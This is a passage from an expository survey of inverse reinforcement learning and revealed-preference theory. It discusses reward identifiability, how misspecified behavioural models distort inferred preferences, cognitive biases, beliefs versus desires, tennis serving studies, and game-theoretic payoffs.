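The correct answers are 73% and B. The two anchors give the wrong town because they attach his rewards to the actions "stay" and "move", but he cares about where he ends up. The state-only assumption does well because it is nearly true of him.

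The best-known method based on state-only rewards is *adversarial IRL*, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018. It trains two models against each other. One produces behaviour, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish that behaviour from the demonstrator's. The discriminator contains a reward g(s) and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s). The function h is meant to absorb any shaping, so that g is a reward that works in other environments.

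Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. They recovered a reward from its behaviour, then disabled and shrank two of its legs so its old way of moving no longer worked. An ant trained on the state-only reward learned a new way to move forward, though not as well as one trained on the true reward. Rewards that could also depend on actions failed to transfer to the altered body. The task suits a state-only reward because moving forward depends mostly on where the body goes.

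Fu and colleagues' theorem applies only where chance plays no part and the reward depends on the state alone. It also requires every pair of states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of direct links. Two states are directly linked if the agent could go to either of them from the same state, which may be one of the two. If two states are not linked, the agent's choices provide no comparison between them.

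Cao and colleagues point out that the theorem's requirements for the actions are imprecise, and that it is false on some readings. For instance, if an agent has only one action, watching it reveals nothing about what it wants, however well linked the states are. Their corrected version also covers actions with random outcomes, as long as the agent has enough different actions in each state. But it still assumes that the reward depends only on the state, so it doesn't apply to the woman who dislikes attending the course.

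### Predictions that don't need the full reward

An observer who wants only to predict behaviour may not need to find the true reward. Rolland and colleagues show when rewards recovered from two environments are enough to predict the agent's policy in a third. Every remaining candidate reward gives the right policy there exactly when watching the agent in that environment would rule out no more candidates. The observer can check this without seeing the agent in the third environment, because the test uses only the transition probabilities and discount factors.

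One experiment used a grid where wind pushes the agent one square further in a random direction. The wind is exogenous, so no number of observed environments can settle the reward. But observing agents under four different wind patterns was enough to train an agent to behave optimally under any other pattern, and more observations added nothing.

In a second test, a firm chose how much to invest while its productivity rose and fell by chance. The matrix had rank 552, but recovering the reward fully would have required 799. The two observed environments still allowed correct predictions for a third, where productivity shocks were 15 times as large as in the more volatile of the two. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment, they could recover all three weights exactly.

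Some predictions can be made from behaviour in a single environment. Van der Laan and colleagues show that if an online platform removes an option, the logarithm of the old policy is enough to predict how users will choose among the remaining ones. Removing an action doesn't affect the comparison between the others, which is the same under every candidate reward. The prediction holds only if the discount factor and the consequences of each remaining action stay the same.

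A known addition to the reward works the same way. If someone pays the traveller an amount worth 0.5 to him for each day that ends in B, every candidate reward implies he will head for B on 82% of days. Economists call these questions *identified counterfactuals*, and Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues published a general treatment of them in 2021.

This partly answers the worry about the Danish car tax. If a tax cut only made new cars cheaper by a known amount, and the economists knew how much buyers cared about money, the ambiguity would cancel out of their forecast. But the model Rawat and Rust describe also recalculates the market for used cars. If the cut changed how quickly cars lose value, it would change the consequences of buying one, and the forecast could then depend on which reward the economists assumed to be zero.

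Researchers studying transfer in 2026 have mostly accepted such assumptions and tried to reduce the remaining errors. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recording drivers on a closed test track to train a car for city streets. If we first estimate the reward from the track data and then find the best policy for the city, any error in the first step passes directly into the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which removes most of the effect of small errors of one kind in the first step. They report that tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with their theory.

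With unlimited data, both approaches give the same answer, which is correct only if the drivers' reward is the same in the city and the anchor is right. If the anchor is wrong, better data and estimation will only make the observer more certain of the wrong reward.

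## What happens when the model of the agent's choices is wrong

A wrong model of how an agent chooses distorts the recovered preferences, much as a wrong anchor does. Suppose a man can have a small prize now or a large one tomorrow. The prizes are worth 6 and 10 to him, but he halves the value of anything he can't have immediately, so he takes the small prize (6 against 5). An observer who assumes that he discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day concludes that the small prize is worth at least 90% as much to him as the large one, when it is worth only 60%. He will make the same choice every time, so seeing him repeat it won't correct her mistake. If she later has to pick one of the prizes for him, she may well pick the wrong one.

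She could discover that something was wrong by offering him the small prize in 30 days or the large one in 31. He halves both values and takes the large prize, which is then worth 5 to him against 3 for the small one. With a constant discount factor, delaying both prizes by a month can't reverse a preference, so her model fits both choices only if he is exactly indifferent each time. But if she allows for noise in his choices, she may attribute one of them to chance.

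All the standard behavioural models are wrong about people to some extent. Orsini and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, found detectable differences between people's behaviour and behaviour simulated with these models. Anyone who uses IRL to study motives therefore has to hope that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of the agent's choices still let an observer with unlimited data recover an accurate enough reward. Their looser standard requires the recovered reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

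By the looser standard, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any agent who has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. Suppose someone values an apple at 3, a pear at 2 and a plum at 1, but takes the apple 60% of the time, the pear 10% and the plum 30%. An observer who assumes this person is Boltzmann-rational will wrongly conclude that they prefer plums to pears, but will be right that they like apples best.

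By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates errors only in the temperature, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates errors only in the weight on entropy. The assumption that the agent is perfectly optimal tolerates no error, even by the looser standard.

The man with the prizes fails the looser standard because the action he takes most often is not the best one by his own values. Someone who chooses between two options and makes random mistakes 40% of the time is easier to understand than someone who always makes the same mistake.

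These results assume that the observer has the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate also proved that, under both criteria, none of the standard models is robust to an error in either one. They presumed at the time that a small error would still leave the recovered reward similar to the true one, and suggested studying this by measuring the distance between rewards.

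### How close is close enough

They carried out that study two years later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use f for the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g for the way the agent really chooses. The agent has a true reward R*, so the observer sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward R that would produce the same policy under her own model, so that f(R) = g(R*). The assumed model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

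1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. The observer's answer is then never further than ε from the truth.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is also at most ε, so the observer would do at least this well if her model were right.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce too, so the observer never sees behaviour that her model rules out.
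4. The two models really are different.

They measure distance with a STARC metric, on which the largest possible distance is 1.

For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy models, they prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when g differs from f and, for some rule t that never moves a reward by more than ε, g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R. The real agent must therefore behave exactly as the observer's model predicts for a reward within ε of its real one. The man with the prizes behaves like an ordinary discounter who values the small prize at 9 or more, so the observer's error depends on how far that reward is from his real one.

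This condition is exact but hard to apply to a person, because few known biases have been proved equivalent to a small change in what someone wants. Skalse and Abate therefore examine some specific errors separately, and the results are much worse than they had expected.

### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

They prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, no behavioural model that is unaffected by potential shaping can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The result covers all the standard models. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

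The traveller, who gets 1 for each day that ends in B, shows why. Suppose his discount factor is 0.91, but the observer thinks it is 0.9. One reward that fits his behaviour under her model gives 181 for arriving in B, −19 for each further day there and −200 for leaving. This is his real reward with a potential of 200 on B, so an agent with this reward and a discount factor of 0.9 would behave exactly as he does. At 0.91, though, staying in B forever is worth about −211 under this reward, so an agent would accept the −200 for leaving and never come back.

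A similar theorem covers wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a man gets a reward of 1 from a bus ride whether or not the bus breaks down, and the bus breaks down 21% of the time. An observer who thinks the rate is 20% can't rule out a reward of 41 for arriving and −159 for a breakdown, because that also averages 1 (0.8 × 41 − 0.2 × 159). At the true rate, it averages −1, and a man who had that reward would stay at home.

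Slight errors about the policy can be just as damaging. The observer might make them because she has seen only a sample of the agent's choices, or because the agent differs slightly from her model. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 after such an error. One traveller might choose B on 50.1% of days and another on 49.9%. Their behaviour is almost the same, but they want to be in different places, so the distance between their rewards is 1.

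These theorems are about what can be guaranteed, and the examples behind them can be strange. Even with the wrong discount factor, the observer will get the traveller's reward right if she assumes that he cares only about which town he ends each day in. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. In their earlier paper, they note that a wrong discount factor can be harmless if the agent gets a reward for only one particular step, because patience then doesn't affect which policies are best.

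The result about nearly identical policies is also less alarming for agents with clear preferences. If the traveller chooses B on 73% of days and the observer thinks he chooses it on 75%, she estimates his bonus at 1.10 instead of 1. STARC metrics ignore the size of a reward, so they penalise a mistake about a weak preference as much as one about a strong preference. The man who chooses B on 50.1% of days would lose only about 0.004 a day, in units of his own noise, if someone moved him to A.

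### Conditions under which the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a negative result. They measure the error in the behavioural model by its KL divergence from the real policy, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

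Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the model but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The demonstrator is strongly biased towards the recorded actions, but only within ranges so narrow that the bias hardly affects the overall policy. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because a real person's bias would have to coincide with the actions in the data.

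Their positive result assumes that the policies are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the parameters, has a single peak and curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make her switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

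expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × expected divergence between the real policy and the model

The expectation on the right is over the states that the person visits, so the model's mistakes about situations that never arise don't raise the limit on the error. Improving the model in the states the person does visit lowers that limit.

Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of reward parameters fits the data best, which excludes the shaped rewards that misled the traveller. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that it is unclear when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that anyone who relies on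 the bound without its conditions could make catastrophic mistakes without knowing it.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If an agent has two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.91, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the divergence is about 4.4. Using a coin toss to predict an agent that always takes the same action gives a divergence of only 0.69.

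The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three small grid worlds, a simulated agent had to avoid lava and could either head for a goal whose value the observer had to infer or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a different direction from the one the agent chose. Hong and colleagues made the agent either underestimate this chance or discount the future too heavily, while the observer assumed it was noisily optimal. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the divergence between the agent's behaviour and the observer's model of it, but less than proportionally.

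Hong and colleagues then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players and used it as the true human behaviour. They started with a model that assumed nearly optimal play and gradually mixed in more of the imitation policy. As they did so, the estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, with no sign that a slightly wrong model led to a very bad estimate.

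This evidence is useful because the pad's real position was known. But the observer had only one number to infer, so she couldn't confuse means with ends as she could with the woman on the course. Each improved model was also a blend of the starting point and the right answer, whereas a psychologist improving a theory of human error has no right answer to mix in.

### Explaining a choice by temptation

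Other researchers have tried to build known biases into the behavioural model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who discount *hyperbolically*, dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures their impatience. If k is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she would rather wait the extra day for the $110. On the 30th day, she will change her mind and take the $100.

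People who discount in this way may or may not foresee how it will affect their later choices. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. She is *naive*, so she doesn't expect to be tempted, and she ends up in the doughnut shop. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*. She knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to the café.

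Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, self-knowledge and noise, given a person's movements. They gave it three trips by the same person, two of which ended at a doughnut shop and one at the café by Beth's longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A version that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the café only as noise.

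They had no true preference to check this against, so they compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought that the person preferred the café. This shows that many people don't simply count visits, but the 95% margin of error was 7 percentage points, so it doesn't show that most people would agree. In another experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then rated explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

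When Evans and colleagues removed the earlier trips and didn't say what the person knew, people offered different explanations. Some thought Alice hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop, or that Beth had been on her way to a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. Both the judges and the program rated mistaken beliefs and simple preferences above temptation as explanations. A few trips are therefore compatible with several accounts of what someone wants, even when the observer has the right list of biases.

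### Biases can make a motive easier to see

An observer who understands a bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Suppose she knows that the man with the prizes halves the value of everything that isn't immediate. He takes the small prize now over the large one later, so the small prize must be worth more than half as much as the large one. He takes the large prize when both are a month away, so the small one must be worth less than the large one. A perfectly patient man with the same preferences would take the large prize both times, and she would learn only that he valued it more.

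Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They altered Bellman's equation to create eight kinds of irrational agent, including ones that were short-sighted, optimistic or mistaken about how much control they had. They calculated what an observer with the correct model would learn about each agent's reward in 20 randomly generated environments, with 64 possible rewards. For seven of the eight biases, there was at least one strength of the bias at which the observer learned more after 30 steps than it would have from a rational agent. The exception was a bias based on loss aversion.

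They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible preferences about speed and other matters. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the preference, so the observer typically gave the right answer a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, that probability rose to about 50%. The short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if the preference for speed was strong enough, and merged otherwise.

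The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, she often did worse than if she had ignored their behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because a better one was beyond its planning horizon. The observer concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good.

The observer didn't need to know the agent's bias exactly. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still inferred the agent's preferences much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

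This can happen in the prize example. Suppose the man is Boltzmann-rational apart from his bias, with a temperature of 1, so he takes the small prize now 73% of the time. The observer knows the large prize is worth 10 to him and wants to work out the value of the small one. She then predicts how often he will take the large prize when he chooses a month in advance.

| What the observer assumes | Inferred value of the small prize | Predicted share of choices for the large prize a month ahead |
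|---|---|---|
| He discounts by 0.9 a day | 10 | 49% |
| He gives everything later a weight of 0.7 | 8 | 80% |
| He gives everything later a weight of 0.5 | 6 | 88% |

The last row is correct. An observer who recognises the bias but underestimates it makes half the error of one who doesn't recognise it, and predicts much better.

Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because nobody knows a real person's reward function, and people's own reports of what they want may also be biased. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect carries over to people, who have mixtures of biases that no one has fully described.

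### Options that the person never considered

An observer can understand how someone chooses among options and still be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both bags will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

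This is a problem for revealed preference in general. Afriat's test, for instance, does not account for whether the shopper noticed the other baskets she could afford.

Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of such errors with simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds. They chose at random which routes the person could demonstrate and which routes the robot thought she could. They then measured how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known her real options. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot usually ended up with the same plan. The worst losses came when the robot wrongly thought the person could demonstrate the best route and also overlooked some routes that she could demonstrate. In the most extreme cases, her choice was, under her true reward, the worst of the routes the robot thought she had, so the robot inferred the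 opposite of what she wanted.

Some errors cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either set of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the larger set for the smaller as the reverse. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then zero, because every harmful error has a helpful counterpart.

Real oversights are rarely so balanced. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square called the "goal", as people might if they took the word to mean the end of the task. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several. When the person demonstrated a long route through some lava, the robot inferred that she had rejected a route that avoided lava altogether. Its plan then earned 0.666 less than it would have if the robot had known which routes she was considering.

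### How much psychology an observer needs

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. They used demonstrations from many similar tasks and learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps. According to Chan and colleagues, the improvement over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited, and Shah's group blamed the brittleness of the neural network used in place of exact planning. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group found biases difficult to learn without prior knowledge. Better networks might help with the brittleness, but they can't remove the need for prior knowledge, since behaviour alone doesn't determine both the behavioural model and the reward.

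How much the observer must know about the agent beforehand depends on what she wants to do with the reward. To find the agent's best policy in a familiar environment, she needs to know very little about its mistakes, as long as it takes the best action more often than any other and she is right about how patient it is and what it expects its actions to lead to. To rank all the agent's possible policies, she needs a nearly exact model of how it chooses, or good reasons to consider only a few simple rewards. If its mistakes are systematic, she needs to know at least what kind they are and which options it considers. A rough estimate of their strength may then be enough, though the evidence for this comes mostly from simulations.

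An observer can predict behaviour well without having this knowledge. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer could predict this person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what the person values. An observer who offers the man his prizes at many different delays can establish that he gives half weight to everything later. But an unbiased man who enjoys a prize twice as much when he doesn't have to wait for it would make the same choices.

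## Whether desires can be told apart from beliefs, alone and in games

An observer can confuse what people believe with what they want, just as an observer can confuse a bias towards the present with a taste for immediate prizes. Suppose a man judges small gambles by their average payoff and will pay up to $2 for a raffle ticket to win a bicycle. He may value the bicycle at $200 and think he has a 1 in 100 chance of winning it, or value it at $100 and think he has a 1 in 50 chance.

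### The objection from belief

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, called the notion of revealed preference unclear and urged economists to abandon it. He thought its defenders were right to want testable theories, but wrong to conclude that they had to avoid mentioning anything subjective.

His main objection is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. Romeo finds Juliet in her tomb, believes she is dead and drinks poison. She is only asleep, so he chose death when a life with her was still possible, but his choice does not show that he preferred death. Guala gives another example, in which Tony and Vince both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vince likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. Unlike the objection from causality, this one applies even to economists who only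 want to describe preferences, not explain anything with them.

Economists have a way to recover beliefs and utilities together. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms behaves as if she had a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point. But this relies on assuming that a prize is worth the same to her whatever else happens. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning $10 if it rains tomorrow and winning $10 if it stays dry. Under Savage's assumption, she thinks rain is 50% likely. But if money is worth three times as much to her on a wet day, when she needs a taxi, she thinks rain is only 25% likely, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Both accounts imply the same bets on the weather. Kőszegi and Rabin needed a similar assumption to infer beliefs from bets on a coin.

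### Describing options as the agent sees them

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists can't ignore beliefs, but denies that this makes preferences mental states. On her view, an economist should describe the options as the agent sees them. Romeo, for example, thought he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and he preferred death. Tony was choosing among the restaurants he thought were open. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism", because beliefs help to define the options but a preference is still a pattern of choice among them.

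Hausman replies that Tony and Vince then no longer make the same choice. Vince eats at Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, while Tony eats there believing that he couldn't. An observer who watches them walk in can't see this difference. To find out what Tony believes, she will probably have to assume something about what he wants. For example, if he tells her that Vesuvio is closed, she can trust him only if she thinks he wants to tell the truth. Hausman accepts that Thoma can answer that economists don't need their own theory of how to find out what people believe.

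Hausman also argues that choices alone are a poor basis for prediction. People usually vote for the candidate they want to win, but no single voter chooses the winner. A woman's vote for P over Q at the last election helps to predict whether she will vote for R or S only because it is evidence of which policies and personalities she favours.

Thoma seems right that someone can consistently treat beliefs as mental states and preferences as patterns of choice, so the objection from belief doesn't refute her version of behaviourism. But it makes that version less attractive, because an economist who uses it can no longer infer preferences from observable choices alone. Changes in belief are also a problem. An economist may know that the man with the raffle ticket will pay $2 for what he thinks is a 1 in 100 chance of a bicycle. To predict what he would pay for a 1 in 50 chance, she has to separate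 how much he values the bicycle from the odds. Thoma could say that this value only summarises what he would pay at various odds. But it would have to stay the same while his beliefs and choices changed, and that is a large part of what it means to be a motive.

### Beliefs about the environment

IRL has the same difficulty, because an agent's actions depend on what it expects them to lead to. Most methods assume that these expectations are correct, which economists call *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption, but without it an observer has far too little information. The two numbers in the traveller's policy weren't enough to determine his four rewards, so they can't also determine his four beliefs about where his actions lead.

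A simpler, one-day version of his problem shows how much depends on beliefs. Suppose he is in A and can pay a fare that costs him 1 for a bus that reaches B 80% of the time. He is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 1 and takes the bus half the time, so the fare must equal the value of reaching B multiplied by the probability he assigns to the bus getting there.

| Chance he gives the bus of reaching B | Value of reaching B | How often he would take the bus if he learned the true chance |
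|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 65% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

An observer who assumes rational expectations will always choose the first row. If the traveller is very pessimistic about buses, she will conclude that he hardly cares about being in B when he longs to be there. Watching him for longer won't help, but telling him the true chance will, as long as he believes her.

### What tennis players believe

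Sometimes an observer can instead infer beliefs from known desires. Professional tennis seems ideal for this because, as Rawat and Rust say, it is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies whether servers aim to the receiver's left, to his right or at his body. A player needs at least four points and a lead of two to win a service game, and a server who misses his first serve gets a second. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only his own strategy. A server who mixes directions in equilibrium must therefore be equally likely to win with each, because otherwise he would gain by using the best one more often.

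For most of the elite players in the study, the serve directions were not equally good. Anderson and colleagues estimated how often each type of serve went in and how often the server then won the point, and used these estimates to calculate the best direction at every score. Serving in those directions would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, at least until Djokovic noticed and adapted.

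Nadal may have misjudged his chances, or he may have known them and planned badly. To find out which, the researchers modelled three kinds of server, who try to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. For each kind, they estimated what the server would have to believe about his serves for his choices to make sense. Across ten pairings of elite players, the point model fitted best in four, the serve model in three and the game model in one. A purely descriptive model fitted best in the other two.

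With the right beliefs, Nadal would have won about as many games against Djokovic by thinking only one point ahead as by planning perfectly. Anderson and colleagues therefore blame the players' mistakes mainly on wrong beliefs.

But the beliefs they recovered depend heavily on how far ahead they assume a player looks. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. If he was thinking about one point at a time, his inferred beliefs imply that he would win 81%. If he was thinking about the whole game, they imply only 64%, which would make him surprisingly pessimistic about his own serve. So to recover beliefs, an observer has to know how the player plans as well as the reward. The estimates have to fit both the players' choices and what happened after each serve, so they are a compromise between what the server seems to think and what is true.

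Researchers also dispute whether the players make mistakes at all. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates matched the equilibrium prediction very closely, and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues think they found large departures from equilibrium because they allowed for serves at the body and treated each game as a connected series of choices.

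Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used data from the same public database but questioned whether winning is all that players want. He studied how much risk they take. A hard serve is more likely to win the point outright and also more likely to miss, while a safe one usually leads to a rally. Players serve more safely than they should if they only want to win. Dupuy assumes that they maximise perfectly and infers that they enjoy winning rallies. In his model, a point won with the serve alone is worth 1 and a point won in a rally is worth β, so a player maximises

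chance of winning the point + (β − 1) × chance of winning it in a rally

He estimated that β was above 1 for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so in statistical terms for 76 of them. If they cared only about winning, the share of points they win on serve would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, which would be worth about $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open. He notes that top players spend about 90% of their practice on rallies, and that many say they play for enjoyment.

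A player who underestimates how often his harder second serves would go in will serve just as cautiously as one who loves rallies. The two studies are about different decisions, so both could be right. But if Dupuy is right, the reward in tennis isn't fully known, and some of what looks like false belief about where to serve could be a taste for certain kinds of point. One test would be to show players their true chances. Those who had simply been mistaken should start to serve differently, while those who enjoy rallies would have no reason to.

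### Hare or stag

Tennis players know that their opponents want to beat them, but in many other games a player's best choice depends on whether she expects the others to cooperate, and an observer can't see what she expects.

In a stag hunt, two hunters each decide whether to hunt hare or stag without knowing what the other will do. Either can always catch a hare alone, which is worth 3. Hunting stag yields v if the other hunter joins in and 0 otherwise. If a hunter thinks the other will join with probability q, hunting stag is worth qv to her on average. If she hunts hare, an observer learns only that qv ≤ 3.

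So v is at most 4 if q is 0.75, at most 10 if q is 0.3 and at most 300 if q is 0.01. If the observer doesn't know q, v has no upper limit. The hunter may not care much for venison, or she may long for it and not trust her neighbour. Hunting stag would reveal more. Since q can't be greater than 1, v would have to be at least 3.

The observer could try to find out q by offering the hunter a small bet on what her neighbour will do. But this again relies on Savage's assumption. If the hunter goes after the stag and her neighbour doesn't, she will go home with nothing, and an extra dollar may then be worth more to her than if they had caught it.

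### Whether choices can define the payoffs of a game

Some game theorists hope to avoid such problems by defining payoffs in terms of choices. Binmore, the best-known defender of this approach, applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version below, Adam's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

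Both would be better off if they both played Dove than if they both played Hawk, but each does better with Hawk whatever the other does. In passages quoted by Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Binmore explains where Adam's numbers come from:

1. Ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had played Dove. If he would play Hawk, give him a higher payoff for Hawk in that column.
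2. Ask what he would do if he knew that Eve had played Hawk. If he would still play Hawk, do the same in the other column.
3. Since his choice doesn't depend on what he knows about Eve, he will play Hawk whatever he guesses about her, provided he is consistent.

On this reading, the theorist assigns Hawk a higher payoff because Adam would choose it, so the higher payoff is not his reason for choosing it. If he played Dove, this would show that he had not been in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs should already reflect any sympathy for Eve or commitment to fairness, so Binmore thinks it is a mistake to use Sen's ideas to argue that people in a Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate.

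Lehtinen agrees that the payoffs should include everything that motivates the players, and that rational players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma will play Hawk. But he argues that their choices in the game can't define the payoffs, because players choose strategies, not outcomes. Adam chooses a row of the table and Eve chooses a column. Adam can't choose between "both play Dove" and "I play Hawk and she plays Dove", because he doesn't control what Eve does. An observer also sees only the outcome the players reach, and so learns nothing directly about how they rank the other outcomes.

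A small game shows how badly a choice of strategy can misrepresent a preference. Player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then picks one of two outcomes:

| Player 1's move | Player 2's options | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A or D | A: 2, 4; D: 0, 3 |
| Right | B or C | B: 3, 2; C: 0, 3 |

Player 1 likes B best. But if he goes right, player 2 will pick C and leave him with nothing, so he goes left and gets A. A theorist who defined his payoffs by this choice would wrongly conclude that he prefers A to B.

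Lehtinen also discusses an example of Hausman's based on *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he does, she accepts or refuses. He can never choose between her acceptance and her refusal, even outside the game, because a choice he made for her wouldn't be her acceptance. If he doesn't propose, an observer can't tell whether he doesn't want to marry her or expects her to say no.

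Binmore can answer that his two questions are about hypothetical choices, which Adam would make outside the game, already knowing what Eve has done. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe such choices. But he points out that an observer cannot discover anyone's actual preferences this way, and that the choice Adam faces in the game is a different one.

Binmore's two questions aren't enough to show that Adam is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They compare his payoffs only within each column, and he would give the same answers if his payoffs were 3 for Dove and 4 for Hawk in both columns. He would then prefer both players choosing Hawk to both choosing Dove, so he would face no dilemma. To rule this out, the theorist has to ask which of those two outcomes he would pick if he could have either, a choice the game never offers him. Lehtinen argues that if hypothetical choices could show how people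 will play, this one would count in favour of Dove, so he thinks theorists shouldn't use any hypothetical choices to analyse the game.

The payoffs still imply that a rational Adam will play Hawk. If he thinks Eve will play Dove with probability p, Hawk is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2 on average and Dove is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Hawk is better by 1 whatever p is, so his beliefs about Eve don't affect his choice. This makes the Prisoner's Dilemma an unusually favourable case for Binmore. In a stag hunt, by contrast, we can't work out what a hunter will do when she has to guess her neighbour's choice just from what she would do if she knew it.

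According to Lehtinen, the prediction that Adam will play Hawk depends on assuming that he is rational, and that assumption isn't true by definition. If Adam plays Dove, there are therefore two possible explanations. Adam may care about Eve or about fairness, in which case the table doesn't describe his payoffs, or the table may be right and he may have chosen irrationally. Binmore's definition rules out the second explanation.

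Binmore is cautious about attributing motives to people who cooperate. About half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. A theorist could say that these subjects care about others' welfare, or that they are unconsciously following a social norm suited to repeated encounters. Binmore notes that both accounts fit the data, but that people's behaviour changes markedly with experience, so a utility function fitted to beginners will predict their later behaviour badly. This is a good reason to doubt that the function describes a stable motive. However, as Lehtinen replies, an unconscious norm is just as psychological as a concern for others.

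### Inferring payoffs from an equilibrium

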